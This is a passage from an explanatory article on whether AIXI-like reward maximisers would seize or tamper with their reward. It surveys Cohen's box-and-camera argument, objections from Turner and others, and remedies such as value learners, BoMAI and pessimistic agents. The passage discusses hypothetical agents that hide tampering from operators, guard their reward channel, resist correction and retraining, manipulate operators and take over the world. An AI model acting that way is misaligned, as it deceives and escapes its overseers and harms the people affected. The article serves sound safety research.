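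Goal misgeneralisation, another failure in reinforcement learning, shows how unusual this asymmetry is. In a typical example, an agent learns a video game in which the star it must reach is always on the right of the screen. When the star appears on the left, the agent still goes right. Cohen says that a better agent would consider both explanations of its past reward, reaching the star and going right, then try one and correct itself, which would bring it back to the designers' goal. With the box and the camera, the same careful testing takes the agent away from that goal.

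### How this differs from the delusion box

Cohen and colleagues explain how an agent could arrive at the high probability that Ring and Orseau assumed. The agent gives the proximal hypothesis some weight from the start because it can think of it, and one successful test raises that weight almost to certainty. If the agent initially gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.01, one cycle with the paper would raise it above the 0.91 that Ring and Orseau's inequality requires for an agent already earning 0.9.

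Unlike the delusion box, the piece of paper is an ordinary object in the same room as the designers, who may see it and take it down. This makes the example more realistic, but Cohen and colleagues therefore need the two assumptions about power, which Ring and Orseau's basic result does not require.

### Objections to the assumptions

The assumption about hypotheses is the most disputed. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that reward is a tool for selecting and shaping an agent, and that the resulting agent need not pursue reward. A podcast host compared this to dog breeding. If someone repeatedly breeds from the dog in each litter that does a trick best, they will get dogs that do the trick, even though no dog in the line has ever received a treat or known that anyone was choosing.

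Cohen replies with the example of an agent that must play a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must spend the first few rounds of each game working out how to raise the score, and then do so. He considers this maximising reward, whatever one calls it. He accepts that an agent trained only on chess could win without such reasoning, and he treats "it believes that reward comes from winning" and "it just wants to win" as two descriptions of the same agent. But he finds it implausible that an agent could collect reward far better than any person, across many new situations, without trying to.

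One critic answered with the example of a monk who knows that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because taking it would change what he cares about. An agent might likewise foresee that tampering would bring reward and decline. Cohen responds that an agent's deeper motive does not matter if it pursues reward in practice, just as one need not know why Edward Snowden wanted to enter the White House to predict what would happen if he tried. That is a fair answer for an agent that pursues reward in every situation, but it does not show that training would produce such an agent, since the monk pursues some rewards and refuses others. AIXI cannot behave like the monk, because its equation defines it as maximising reward and nothing else.

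The host also raised the example of evolution, which selected humans for the number of their surviving descendants without making most people care about that number. Cohen thinks evolution is a slow optimiser that responds only to what has actually happened. Sperm banks are recent, so evolution has had no time to adapt people to them. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could test its agent on imagined situations like this before they occurred.

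Cohen himself gave a counterexample to the second assumption. He and Hutter had designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome any plausible hypothesis predicts, and that asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. Such an agent does not weigh information in the ordinary way and may never hold up the paper. Cohen defends the assumption by arguing that developers are unlikely to arrive at such a design unless they aim for it.

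Chess is an exception to the third assumption. "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis for a chess program than one involving the planet Earth, a computer and a memory cell, so the program would have no reason to use a move to test the longer one. Cohen concedes this, but argues that an agent doing economically useful work will have to understand cameras and computers anyway, and that the proximal hypothesis then adds little to what it already knows. Somebody could keep powerful agents in toy worlds and apply the results elsewhere, as researchers do when they use a program to predict the shapes of proteins. Cohen expects this to become less attractive once agents can choose useful toy problems better than people can.

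Cohen thinks that anyone who claims that a brilliant agent has no way to run a test while risking little reward needs to prove it for the case in question. But he also expects people to switch off an agent that they see interfering with its reward, which is a reason to doubt that such a test is available. A test that they might notice could lose the agent all its future reward, so the agent would have to hide the paper or make blocking the camera look like an accident. An actual accident could also provide the test without any decision by the agent, for example if a visitor wearing a large number walked between the camera and the box.

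Cohen later recognised that he had overlooked agents that know they will receive no more rewards to learn from, and so cannot run the test the argument requires. He fitted this case under the fourth assumption by treating an impossible test as infinitely expensive. Such an agent would stay uncertain and try to satisfy both hypotheses. It would hold a "1" in front of the camera and guard it, and would also try to raise the number on the box.

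People have questioned the last two assumptions mostly because taking control of anything large is difficult. One suggestion is that other advanced agents could stand guard, but Cohen points out that these agents would also be reward-maximisers. A stronger agent could offer to secure everybody's reward, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. Of the six assumptions, Cohen considers the second, third and fourth the most likely to fail, and all three belong to the part of the argument that leads up to the test.

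One of the hosts doubts that the difference between the hypotheses matters as much as the threat of interruption. They argue that an agent certain of the distal hypothesis would also lose reward if someone interfered, and so might seek power. Cohen agrees that it might. But under the distal hypothesis, the agent could use that power only to raise the number on the box, which by definition means making the world better. If the reward came instead from a person reporting how satisfied they were, a distal agent would have to consider that taking over the world might leave that person dissatisfied.

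### When the sensor is wrong

Everitt and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already proved that rewards alone cannot reveal what the designers value. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the world is always in one of a set of states and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In a corrupt reward Markov decision process, each state s has a true reward and an observed reward. A corruption function C turns one into the other:

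$$\hat r(s)=C_s(\dot r(s))$$

The agent sees only the observed reward on the left, while the designers judge it by the true reward inside the bracket. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The observed reward is then at its maximum, although the robot is doing nothing useful.

Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem states that, without further assumptions, no learning method can solve corrupted-reward problems in general. For example, suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in room A and 0 in room B, and its sensor either works or swaps the two values. The robot's observations are the same in both cases, so its behaviour must be the same too. If it spends a fraction p of its time in room A, it falls short of the best possible true reward by 1 − p per cycle when the sensor works and by p per cycle when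 it doesn't. One of these is always at least ½. The worst possible policy falls short by 1, so no policy can cut the worst-case shortfall by more than half, and the one that achieves this splits its time evenly and ignores its rewards. Everitt and colleagues prove the same factor-of-two limit in general. They also found that Bayesian agents that try to correct for the corruption can do almost as badly as possible, even under strong simplifying assumptions.

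The theorem is about true reward, but AIXI maximises observed reward, and by that standard the robot in the shower has made no mistake. Everitt and colleagues ask whether any agent could learn the true reward from the observed reward, whereas Cohen and colleagues ask what an agent would come to believe about the source of its observed reward.

The answer to the second question is more hopeful if the agent receives more than rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns what the shower is worth only by standing in it, where the sensor fails. Richer feedback lets it learn about the shower from elsewhere. A supervisor might carefully grade some of the states, or the robot might watch people and notice that they do not spend all day in the shower, as in inverse reinforcement learning. If three sources report on the shower and at most one is wrong, the majority will be right. Everitt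 and colleagues conclude that such feedback can sometimes remove the problem completely when systematic sensory errors cause the corruption.

They also show that choosing at random among high-reward states gives partial protection against a faulty sensor. Suppose a hundred states have a high observed reward and the sensor is wrong in two of them. A robot that picks one of the hundred at random ends up in a bad state 2 per cent of the time, while one that always goes to the highest reading may end up in a bad state every time.

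The majority argument needs most of the sources to remain honest, and an agent that can tamper with all of them breaks that condition. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen makes a similar point about inverse reinforcement learning. An agent that learns from human behaviour receives it as recordings that someone has entered into a machine. The agent could infer that the purpose of the recorded actions was to put recordings of human behaviour into the machine. If it did, it would seize the machine to keep such recordings coming. Cohen allows that the agent might find this explanation less plausible from the start than the corresponding one in the example of the box and the camera.

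## The case that the reward signal is at fault and the Bayesian planner is not

An agent whose score depends on its input can do well by controlling that input, whether it carries rewards or recordings of human behaviour. This has little to do with how the agent learns or plans, since only the bracketed sum of rewards in the AIXI equation determines what counts as best. Several theorists therefore blame that sum, and argue that a universal Bayesian planner with a different goal would leave its input alone. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets reward-maximisers aside in a note because they may hijack their own reward, and instead discusses future AI whose utility function values states of affairs.

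Each proposal changes one property of AIXI and keeps most of the others. If the altered agent no longer has a reason to tamper with its reward, the argument for seizure depends on that property.

### A goal written over the history

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function that scores the agent's history. He called the result an observation-utility maximiser. The rest of Hutter's definition of AIXI can stay the same.

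The history contains the agent's actions as well as its percepts. If a cleaning robot is scored only on its camera's pictures, it gets the same score for sweeping the floor as for sticking a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box because its goal likewise depends only on its observations. A function of the whole history can give the robot a score of 0 for using the photograph, because the history records that action.

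A suitable function therefore exists in principle. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if some fixed behaviour reliably does the task, a function of the history can reward only that behaviour. In one of their grid puzzles, where the agent has to bring a diamond to a goal area, the function gives reward only if the agent steps up once, steps right and then stops. They add that nobody would use such a function, since programming the behaviour directly would be easier. This is a serious objection to Dewey's first design, because people want a learning agent for tasks that they cannot spell out. A designer free to choose any function could also choose a bad one. The sum of the reward numbers in the agent's percepts is a function of the history, and an agent with the goal of maximising it is AIXI.

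Dewey's second design, the value learner, does not need a finished goal. The agent has a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on the history. It scores a possible future h<sub>m</sub>, the history up to the last cycle that counts, by

$$\sum_{U}P(U\mid h_m)\,U(h_m)$$

The agent judges each future by the goals that the evidence in that future would support. *Value learners and wireheading*, a post on LessWrong, reports Dewey's argument that no deliberate action can raise the probability of a utility function if the probabilities are well behaved, so the agent can't expect to make an easy goal more likely by collecting evidence for it. If an agent gives a candidate utility function a probability of 0.7, asking its trainer may make it more or less sure, but the average of its possible later probabilities has to be 0.7. The post objects that this makes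 the agent safe only if its designers understand and trust the overarching utility function that it applies at its horizon. If they give the agent a starting goal and rules for updating it, the goal can develop in surprising directions, some much like wireheading.

### Scoring the model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, defines utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its history. The agent infers this model from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the model's variables. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs, whom he can neither see nor hear. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from this that they are reasonably happy.

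In one of his examples, the world contains a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. At each step the agent guesses the switch's next position and gets a utility of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A display shows the agent the switch's position, but the agent can override the display and make it show anything. This override is a simple delusion box.

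An agent that watches the display knows what comes next in three steps out of four and has to guess in the other, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that keeps the override on never learns where the switch is, so it is right half the time and averages 0.5. Hibbard's agent therefore does not keep the override on.

If the utility function instead counts a guess as right when it matches the display, the agent can guess anything, make the display agree, and score 1 at every step, which is better than 0.875. Both versions have the same world, beliefs and method of planning, and differ only in whether the score depends on the switch in the agent's model or on the display. This is good evidence that the override attracts AIXI because AIXI's score is a percept.

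However, the goal gives the agent no further reason to avoid the box. The agent values the display only as a source of information, and one look after each possible change is enough, so it would lose nothing by overriding the display for the other three steps. Hibbard makes the related point that in a world without chance events, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation.

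Hibbard also proves that the agent would not rewrite its utility function into one that the box could satisfy, assuming that it discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment cannot read or alter its program, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges any rewrite by its present utility function, under which pursuing some other goal cannot be an improvement. In his later note, Hibbard gives the same reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He can foresee that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now.

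The weak point is the link between the goal and the model. Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what they want and rely on an algorithm to find the matching part of the model. In the example, "the environment variable that is observed" matches only the switch. Hibbard's more realistic goal, a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, requires the agent to find John Smith and his health in a model that no one wrote. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. If the description matches John Smith's medical record, the agent will optimise the record instead of his health.

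Hibbard expects people who build agents for the physical world to know it well enough to write descriptions that match it. He concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that a bad model would cause simpler disasters before wireheading became a concern. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. That answers the worry about false models, but in the medical record case the model could be perfectly accurate. Hibbard also relies on two examples rather than a general proof.

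### Reward as evidence about the goal

Writing a utility function is hard, while giving a reward only requires somebody to react to what the agent does. Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to keep this convenience in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function, and tries to maximise that function instead of the reward.

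Their chess example shows that this is not enough. The game can end in a neutral position or a loss. The agent considers two utility functions, which both give the neutral position 0. "Losing is bad", with probability 2/3, gives a loss −1, while "losing is good", with probability 1/3, gives it +1. The agent can also rig its reward sensor to read 1 whatever happens.

| Plan | What the sensor reads | What the agent then believes | Expected value |
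|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | Unchanged | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 (probability 2/3) or 1 (probability 1/3) | Whichever function the reading supports | −1/3 |
| Lose, rigged sensor | 1 | Losing is good | 1 |

An agent that treats its reward as evidence of what is good loses on purpose and rigs the sensor to read 1, because that reading after a loss fits only the belief that losing is good. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent assigns each action the same value as an ordinary reward-maximiser does, so treating the reward as evidence makes no difference as long as the agent can choose its evidence.

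They therefore restrict the agent's actions. The agent has two ways to predict the reward in a state s. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will read r, and C(r | s) is the probability that a utility function drawn from the agent's current beliefs gives s the value r. The two should agree if the sensor is accurate. The agent may take an action only if they agree for every possible reward in every state the action could lead to. A loss with a rigged sensor fails this test, since B gives a reading of 1 a probability of 1 and C gives it 1/3. The best remaining plan is the neutral position, at 0.

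The restriction works because it stops the agent from shifting its own beliefs in a direction it has chosen. When B and C agree, the agent's expected belief in a utility function u after the reward is

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)$$

which is its belief beforehand. This is close to a principle that Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, called the conservation of expected ethics. The value of an action then depends only on the states it leads to and the agent's present beliefs about utility, and the reward drops out of the sum. The agent can still learn from the reward that arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking in a fridge. The decision to look should not change anyone's opinion about whether there is milk inside, though seeing the milk should. Rigging the sensor is like looking while holding a picture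 of milk in front of one's eyes.

A small simulation combined each of five situations with a sensor that was honest, inverted, stuck at the worst reward or stuck at the best. The reward-maximiser always chose the sensor stuck at the best reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states with an honest sensor.

One advantage is that the designers do not have to list the actions that count as tampering. However, the result covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and someone has to supply beliefs about utility that agree with the sensor predictions wherever the sensor is accurate. In the simulation, two states where the sensor was known to be accurate were enough to work out these beliefs, but there were only ten candidate utility functions.

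The candidate functions might also include "whatever number the sensor reports", which is the proximal hypothesis stated as a goal. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that this function makes tampering desirable and fits every reward the agent could receive, so no evidence can rule it out. They suggest that its prior weight may be too small to matter, but do not show this.

### Two kinds of tampering

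Everitt and Hutter's later work with other colleagues uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows between the agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions through that variable to a reward. The method can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible.

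Everitt and colleagues distinguish reward-function tampering, which alters the program that turns information about the world into a reward, from input tampering, which alters the information that program receives. In the example of the box and the camera, rewriting the digit-reading program would be reward-function tampering, and holding up the paper would be input tampering.

Their remedy for reward-function tampering is to judge every plan by the current reward function, even if the plan would change that function, a principle Schmidhuber had already used in the Gödel Machine. They illustrate it with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program wrongly starts out rewarding rocks. A user corrects the program if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that change what the program rewards.

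| How the agent judges and plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Sets the program to pay for both rocks and diamonds, and collects both |
| By the current program, allowing for the fact that a corrected program would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By the current program, as if it would go on following that program | Does not avoid the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds |

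The agent in the middle row has no interest in inflating its reward, but it protects a faulty goal from the people trying to fix it. This is the defence step of the reward-seizure claim, except that the agent guards its reward program instead of its reward channel. The planner is partly at fault, because Everitt and colleagues had to change the planning as well to remove this step. As a result, the agent in the last row ignores a true fact about its own future behaviour.

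The result also requires that the reward program affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on later versions of the program. Otherwise, an agent might change its program to convince others that it will cooperate.

The current reward program does not protect against input tampering, because it would read the "1" on the piece of paper just as any later version would. To address this, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of computing the reward from the agent's beliefs. If the agent knows that it is holding up a piece of paper, its beliefs about the box do not change. But the reward program must interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose the pair (0.9, 0.1) means that the agent is 90 per cent sure of state 1. If further training reversed the order of the pair, the same reward program would encourage the opposite behaviour.

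Everitt and colleagues also consider having the agent work out which reward program the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, safe routine. The agent's real actions cannot affect the answer, so it has no reason to manipulate the user's choice. It may still want to learn the answer sooner, and they mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

Several of these remedies can be combined, and Everitt and colleagues argue that, under reasonable assumptions, the resulting agent has no incentive to tamper. They leave open how to specify a good reward function. This problem is harder for AIXI than for the agent in the grid, because an agent can only judge imagined futures by its current reward program if it has a program to run on them. AIXI only receives rewards as numbers, perhaps from a trainer at a keyboard.

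### A horizon that ends at the door

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, kept the reward signal and changed the agent's horizon. Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI counts only the reward of the current episode, which ends if the operator opens the door to leave.

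BoMAI cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received every reward it is maximising. Power outside the room therefore cannot increase its reward, however long the episode lasts. A short horizon alone would not ensure this. In the earlier example, where seizing the channel took five cycles, an agent with a horizon of twenty cycles still gained by doing so.

BoMAI is still meant to be highly capable. It plans with its single most probable hypothesis, whereas AIXI uses the whole mixture. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and this happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from it. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of calling the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, provided that its hypotheses include the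 true environment and the mentor's policy. They expect it to do far better. Like AIXI, it is far beyond what any real computer could run, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives.

The room does not by itself guarantee safety, because BoMAI plans with a hypothesis about the room, and a false hypothesis could fit every past reward while linking the reward to events outside. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a caveat to the intuitive argument and choose the hypotheses and their prior weights with it in mind. Under a further assumption, they prove that BoMAI is probably unambitious in the limit, which gives little assurance about its early episodes.

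The door also does not protect the operator, who is inside the room and types the reward. If flattery, deceit or a threat on the screen would bring a higher reward before the episode ends, a reward-maximiser has a reason to use it. BoMAI is evidence that an agent will seize resources in the outside world only if its horizon reaches there, but it does not show that an agent with a shorter horizon would earn its reward honestly.

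### Planning for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter's 2020 pessimistic agent also keeps the reward signal, but it plans for the worst plausible hypothesis, whereas AIXI averages over all its hypotheses.

Suppose the box in Cohen's example shows 0.6 and 100 cycles remain, so honest work earns a total reward of 60. If the agent instead holds a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera, it might earn 100, or its operators might notice and cut off its reward after one cycle, leaving it with 1. An agent that averages over these outcomes and puts the risk of being cut off at 10 per cent expects about 90 from cheating, so it holds up the sheet. A pessimistic agent compares the worst case, 1, with 60 and carries on working. Both agents want reward equally, so the claim that an agent will prefer to seize its reward depends on how the planner treats uncertainty as well as on the goal.

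A pessimistic agent's behaviour depends on which hypotheses it counts as plausible. If accidents have taught it that only the camera's view matters, and long experience has convinced it that nobody checks the camera, then the worst plausible result of holding a paper up to the camera is a reward of 100, and pessimism no longer restrains it. But an agent that takes too many dangers seriously will reject every plan, including useful ones, and leave the work to its mentor.

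### AIXI with any utility function

Hutter has since returned to the question of AIXI's goal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) start from the argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose to give it. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over histories of actions and percepts, as Dewey did, and develop the mathematics to make this rigorous.

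They prove that a best plan exists if the utility function is continuous, roughly meaning that events in the very distant future can barely change the score. Without this condition there may be no best plan. For example, if an agent can press a button once and earns 1 − 1/t for pressing it at step t, it should press eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. Hutter's agent that never took its holiday had the same problem.

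Some programs stop printing percepts, which leaves some of the mixture's weight on histories that break off. Theorists have usually treated this weight as a probability of death. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that one can equally well treat it as ignorance about what comes next, and assume the worst.

In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. The first step's reward has a weight of one half, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the agent treats the end of percepts as death, with no further reward, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so it chooses action 1. If the agent treats the end of percepts as ignorance, it assumes the lowest possible reward from then on, here 1. Always taking action 2 is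 then worth 4/3, so it chooses action 2. The two readings agree when the lowest possible reward is 0.

An agent that expects no reward after its percepts stop has a reason to keep receiving them, which matters for the defence step. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions can also assign values to histories that end, so a designer could in principle choose how much the agent values an ending.

They describe their analysis as exploratory and do not say which utility function to choose. Their class of utility functions includes the ordinary sum of rewards. It also includes the goals of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, both of which use the delusion box. A designer who wants a clean floor still has to specify which sequences of actions and camera pictures count as a clean floor.

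## The case against generalising from AIXI

Changing AIXI's goal makes people safer only if the agents engineers build would otherwise act like AIXI, and some critics doubt that they would. These critics agree that AIXI would seize its reward, but they attribute this to Hutter's definition of AIXI and consider it weak evidence about machines that learn by training.

In July 2026, AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organisation, announced that it would use variants of AIXI to study the dangers of advanced AI and possible remedies. Its founders believe that long-horizon reinforcement learners that never stop learning "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. They admit that this claim still needs a more rigorous argument.

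### Convergence in theory and in practice

A critic who commented on the announcement split this belief into a theoretical claim and a practical one. The critic finds it plausible that, in theory, one can define a series of long-horizon agents that gets closer and closer to AIXI, but sees little reason to believe that systems trained by the usual methods will do so as developers make them more capable and extend their horizons.

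The theoretical claim is easy to support, because an agent would get closer to AIXI's mixture as it ran more programs for longer. But developers do not build commercial systems this way, so a series of such agents is poor evidence about those systems.

An argument for the practical claim could start from performance. Shane Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by the weighted average of reward that AIXI maximises. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI must eventually outperform any specialised method as the tests widen towards all computable tasks. If developers keep choosing systems that do well on more and more kinds of task, their scores should rise towards AIXI's.

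However, two agents with almost the same score can behave very differently in one world. Suppose the best possible total reward in any environment is 1, and a world with a badly guarded reward cable has a weight of 2<sup>−30</sup>. An agent that earns nothing in that world loses less than a billionth of a point from its average. If it left the cable alone in every world that had one, the losses might add up to a large amount. But developers choose tasks in which they hope nothing can reach the cable. On those tasks, an agent that would seize the cable and an agent that would not can score the same.

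### Reward as a goal and reward as a signal

The critic's main objection is that AIXI solves the wrong problem, because it only has to maximise a number, whereas designers use reward to tell an agent what they want it to do. The difference does no harm in simple computer games, where the program is too weak to cheat and its designers do want it to get the highest score, but a stronger agent may wirehead.

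On this view, the 2022 argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne is unsurprising, because their learners solve a problem in which reward never had to communicate anything. Cohen's magic box doesn't change this. It makes the reward an accurate message, but the agent uses only the number.

Cohen and colleagues had conceded something similar in their work on BoMAI, writing that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks" because it eventually degenerates into reward hijacking. They set out to design a different agent. The critic and Cohen therefore largely agree about what AIXI does, but disagree about whether trained systems share the feature of AIXI that causes this behaviour.

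Rewards can be poor signals even when nobody tampers with them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, points out that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will lead to it. Someone might reward a cleaning robot for filling a bucket with soapy water, because a full bucket usually comes before a clean floor. A robot that treats the reward as its goal may fill buckets all day, while one that treats it as evidence of what the person wants could work out that the bucket is only a means. But treating reward as evidence does not remove the danger by itself. Everitt and Hutter's chess-playing agent treated reward this way and still lost on purpose and rigged its sensor until they restricted its actions.

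The critic thinks that advanced AI faces something more like an assistance game, in which the agent must help a person whose goals it does not know. The critic objects that Cohen's warning about agents that learn from recorded human behaviour assumes an agent of unlimited ability but only the crudest possible signals from the person. The critic also points out that people learn what others want even though they perceive the world only through their senses. That comparison proves that some learners can look past their own senses, but not that training will produce one, since people start with brains that evolved for living with other people.

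Current practice partly supports the critic. Developers first pretrain a model to predict a huge amount of data, mostly human writing. They then train it by reinforcement learning on separate, finite tasks, with a fairly secure reward channel. Short tasks are easier to judge than long ones, and pretraining may make the model's behaviour in new situations easier to predict. The critic calls this arrangement "sticky" because it solves the signalling problem, and expects developers to move to broader tasks only if reward keeps working as a signal.

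This explains why developers would abandon a system that visibly misread its rewards, but it is less reassuring about a system that misreads them only when it can do so without consequences. Cohen's agent behaves well until it finds a way to test its camera that sacrifices little reward, so developers might extend its horizon several times before they noticed anything wrong.

### What a reward does to a network

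In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner uses the mechanics of training to cast doubt on the practical claim. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He argues that deep reinforcement learning probably won't produce an agent whose main goal is reward.

In a note added in 2023, Turner said that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. These adjust the network that chooses the actions, without building a model of the world to plan with. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, changes the network after an action by

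$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α is the step size. The larger the reward, the more the update raises the probability of that action. AIXI chooses actions by comparing totals that include reward. Under REINFORCE, the network can choose actions without ever receiving R, which is used only to update the network afterwards. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" makes it sound like something the agent must want.

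Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot later learns that the button causes the updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again. Turner sees no reason for the robot to press it, because no earlier update strengthened a choice that the robot made to get an update. A robot that cares about tidying would also have a reason not to press the button, because it would foresee that this would change what it cares about, which is the reason Hibbard gave for avoiding methamphetamine.

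One objection is that training selects agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that coincides with reward during training. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Cohen's example of the box and the camera relies on the same kind of ambiguity, but Cohen's agent notices it and runs a test to settle it. A network that acts on patterns from its training may never run such a test.

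Some theorems guarantee that a learning method will find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner illustrates them with value iteration, which keeps a value for every situation and repeatedly passes it back to the situations that lead there. If drugs on the far side of the world brought a huge reward, that value would eventually reach the agent's present situation and lead it to seek the drugs. But the theorems assume that the agent tries every action at least once. Such an agent would soon kill itself, so Turner concludes that real agents will not explore this way and the theorems do not apply to them.

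Suppose that a robot trained with the REINFORCE rule can put rubbish away for a reward of 0.5 or press its own button for a reward of 1, and that it presses the button with probability p. If a single parameter controls the choice, the average update pushes that parameter towards pressing the button in proportion to 0.5 × p × (1 − p).

| Probability of pressing the button (p) | Average push towards the button |
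|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |

Training always favours pressing the button, so a robot trained forever would eventually learn to press it. But a robot that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing it on each attempt has only about a 1 per cent chance of doing so even once in ten thousand attempts, and training can't strengthen an action the robot never takes. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

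Turner agrees that AIXI would always kill people and then wirehead forever, unless its designers gave it something like a constant reward, which would make every action equally good. He considers this behaviour "not practically relevant to alignment" because, as far as he knows, AIXI is not the limit of any real system trained by reinforcement learning.

### Gaps in Turner's argument

An agent that looks ahead and ranks its plans by predicted reward pursues reward however its designers trained it. AIXI is such an agent, so the argument from policy gradients does not apply to it. The essayist Gwern has argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a question on LessWrong, asked for proofs or experiments showing how broad that range is. Turner allows that some algorithm may train reward optimisers.

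He also names a condition that could favour them, which is training on many kinds of task. A habit of working out what earns reward could grow stronger on every task, while a habit that helps only with mazes grows stronger only on mazes. Turner answers that training selects just as hard for doing the tasks, and that seeking reward is only one of the motives that would produce this behaviour. Cohen's example of an agent that must learn one unfamiliar video game after another involves this kind of varied training.

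Turner wrote the essay before he had analysed pretrained language models. The robot in his essay learns to tidy up before it knows anything about the button. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about reward, training and cheating before it receives its first reward, so it may already have a habit of reasoning about reward that the updates can strengthen. This weakens the part of his argument that depends on the order in which an agent learns things, but it doesn't show that reward would become the model's main goal.

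Even a robot with no interest in reward might take the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks in one of its notes that the robot would probably want to control the button so that nobody could change its values in a way it would reject. Turner's argument therefore challenges the preference step of the reward-seizure claim but leaves a version of the defence step intact. The robot would guard the button to stop anyone pressing it, whereas AIXI would hold it down, but both would resist retraining.

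### Language models and the two halves of AIXI

In the discussion of AIXI Labs' announcement, one of its members called large language models the "best known AIXI approximation". Genewein and colleagues explain how this could be so. Pretraining teaches a network to predict text, and predicting well over an enormous range of text is a limited form of the universal prediction that Solomonoff defined. AIXI's design would add explicit planning to such a predictor. They leave open how far current agent software does this, and how far models learn to plan implicitly when developers fine-tune them with rewards. They call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

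If the arguments are right, they apply mainly to the mixture that AIXI uses to predict. The claim that reward-maximising agents seize their reward depends on the sum of rewards in the square bracket of AIXI's equation, and a program can predict text very well without any such sum. Progress towards ideal prediction is therefore not evidence that a system will prefer to seize its reward.

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen also distinguished prediction from maximisation. He said he would be happiest if developers ignored his own designs and used only imitation learning, which trains a program to predict what a person would do. No person has ever taken over the world, so a program that did so would be making an egregious prediction error. He acknowledged that others in AI safety disagree.

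Developers train chatbots both to imitate human text and to score well, so chatbots fall somewhere between an imitator and a maximiser. Cohen discussed a design called a quantiliser, which imitates a person but keeps only the top fraction q of that person's usual results. If the imitator gives an action a probability of ε, the quantiliser gives it at most ε/q. Suppose the imitator gives a probability of one in a million to an action that no person would take but that it cannot rule out. If q is one in ten, the quantiliser takes that action with a probability of at most one in 100,000. If q is one in a trillion, the limit disappears, and the quantiliser will take the action if that action scores highest, as a maximiser would. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no setting for q, so developers cannot use q to tell how close a chatbot is to a maximiser.

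### The modest stance

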